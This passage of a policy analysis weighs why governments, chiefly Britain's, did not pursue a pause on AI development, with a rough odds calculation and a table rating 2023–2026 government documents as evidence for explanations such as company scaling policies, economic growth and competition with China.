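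How much this counts against the scaling-policy explanation depends on which version of it is meant. Anthropic was only one of several companies with a policy, and an official who relied on the others might not have worried. Governments are also slow, and three or seven months is not long. Some ministers may never have heard about the change, but that would weaken the explanation, because a minister who did not notice the pledge disappear was probably not relying on it.

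Another possibility is that scaling policies mattered in 2023, when they gave officials something to adopt, but had stopped mattering by 2026. The test cannot confirm or rule this out, because British officials who learned in 2023 to respond to fears of catastrophe by testing AI models could have kept doing so after they forgot where the idea came from.

A rough calculation suggests that the lack of public change in governments' positions is modest evidence against the scaling-policy explanation. Suppose the chance of seeing no change is 0.6 if governments were relying on company pledges in 2026, allowing for delay and inattention, and 0.95 if they had passed over a pause for other reasons. Even odds then become about 1.6 to 1 against the scaling-policy explanation. This result is based on what governments did when circumstances changed, and depends little on the wording of their speeches.

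### The documents set against the causes

Published texts are better evidence of dates than of motives, so the table rates each item separately for each thing it might show. The table has no row for the Paris explanation because none of these officials or legislators gave the summit's change of direction as a reason.

| Document | Explanation it favours | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Two British written answers, April 2023 | Growth, with the white paper offered in place of a pause | High for timing. Low for motive, as both came from one agreed line |
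| US Senate hearing, May 2023 | China, and doubt that anyone could enforce a pause | Fairly high for the senators' own views, which they gave without notice. Low for the Biden administration |
| Camrose's speech to the Lords, July 2023 | Growth | High for timing. His silence about a pause is weak evidence |
| British guide to company safety and Bletchley notes, October and November 2023 | Scaling policy | High that officials knew and used the idea. Low that it displaced a pause |
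| Response to the Commons science committee, November 2023 | Scaling policy, in part | Moderate. The guide helped to justify delay, but the delay was to an AI law |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Scaling policy | Low to moderate, since many governments negotiated the wording |
| Sceptical peers, January 2026 | Verification and growth, plus American obstruction | Fairly high for the peers' own views. Low for the government's, except as a lead to follow up |
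| Lloyd's reply, January 2026 | Growth and national competition | Low for motive. "The best way to proceed" barely favours any explanation |
| Kendall's speech, April 2026 | Growth and national competition | Moderate for a unilateral pause. Almost nil for a coordinated one |
| No public shift after Anthropic's change, February to September 2026 | Any explanation other than scaling policy | Moderate against present reliance on company pledges. Nil for their effect in 2023 |
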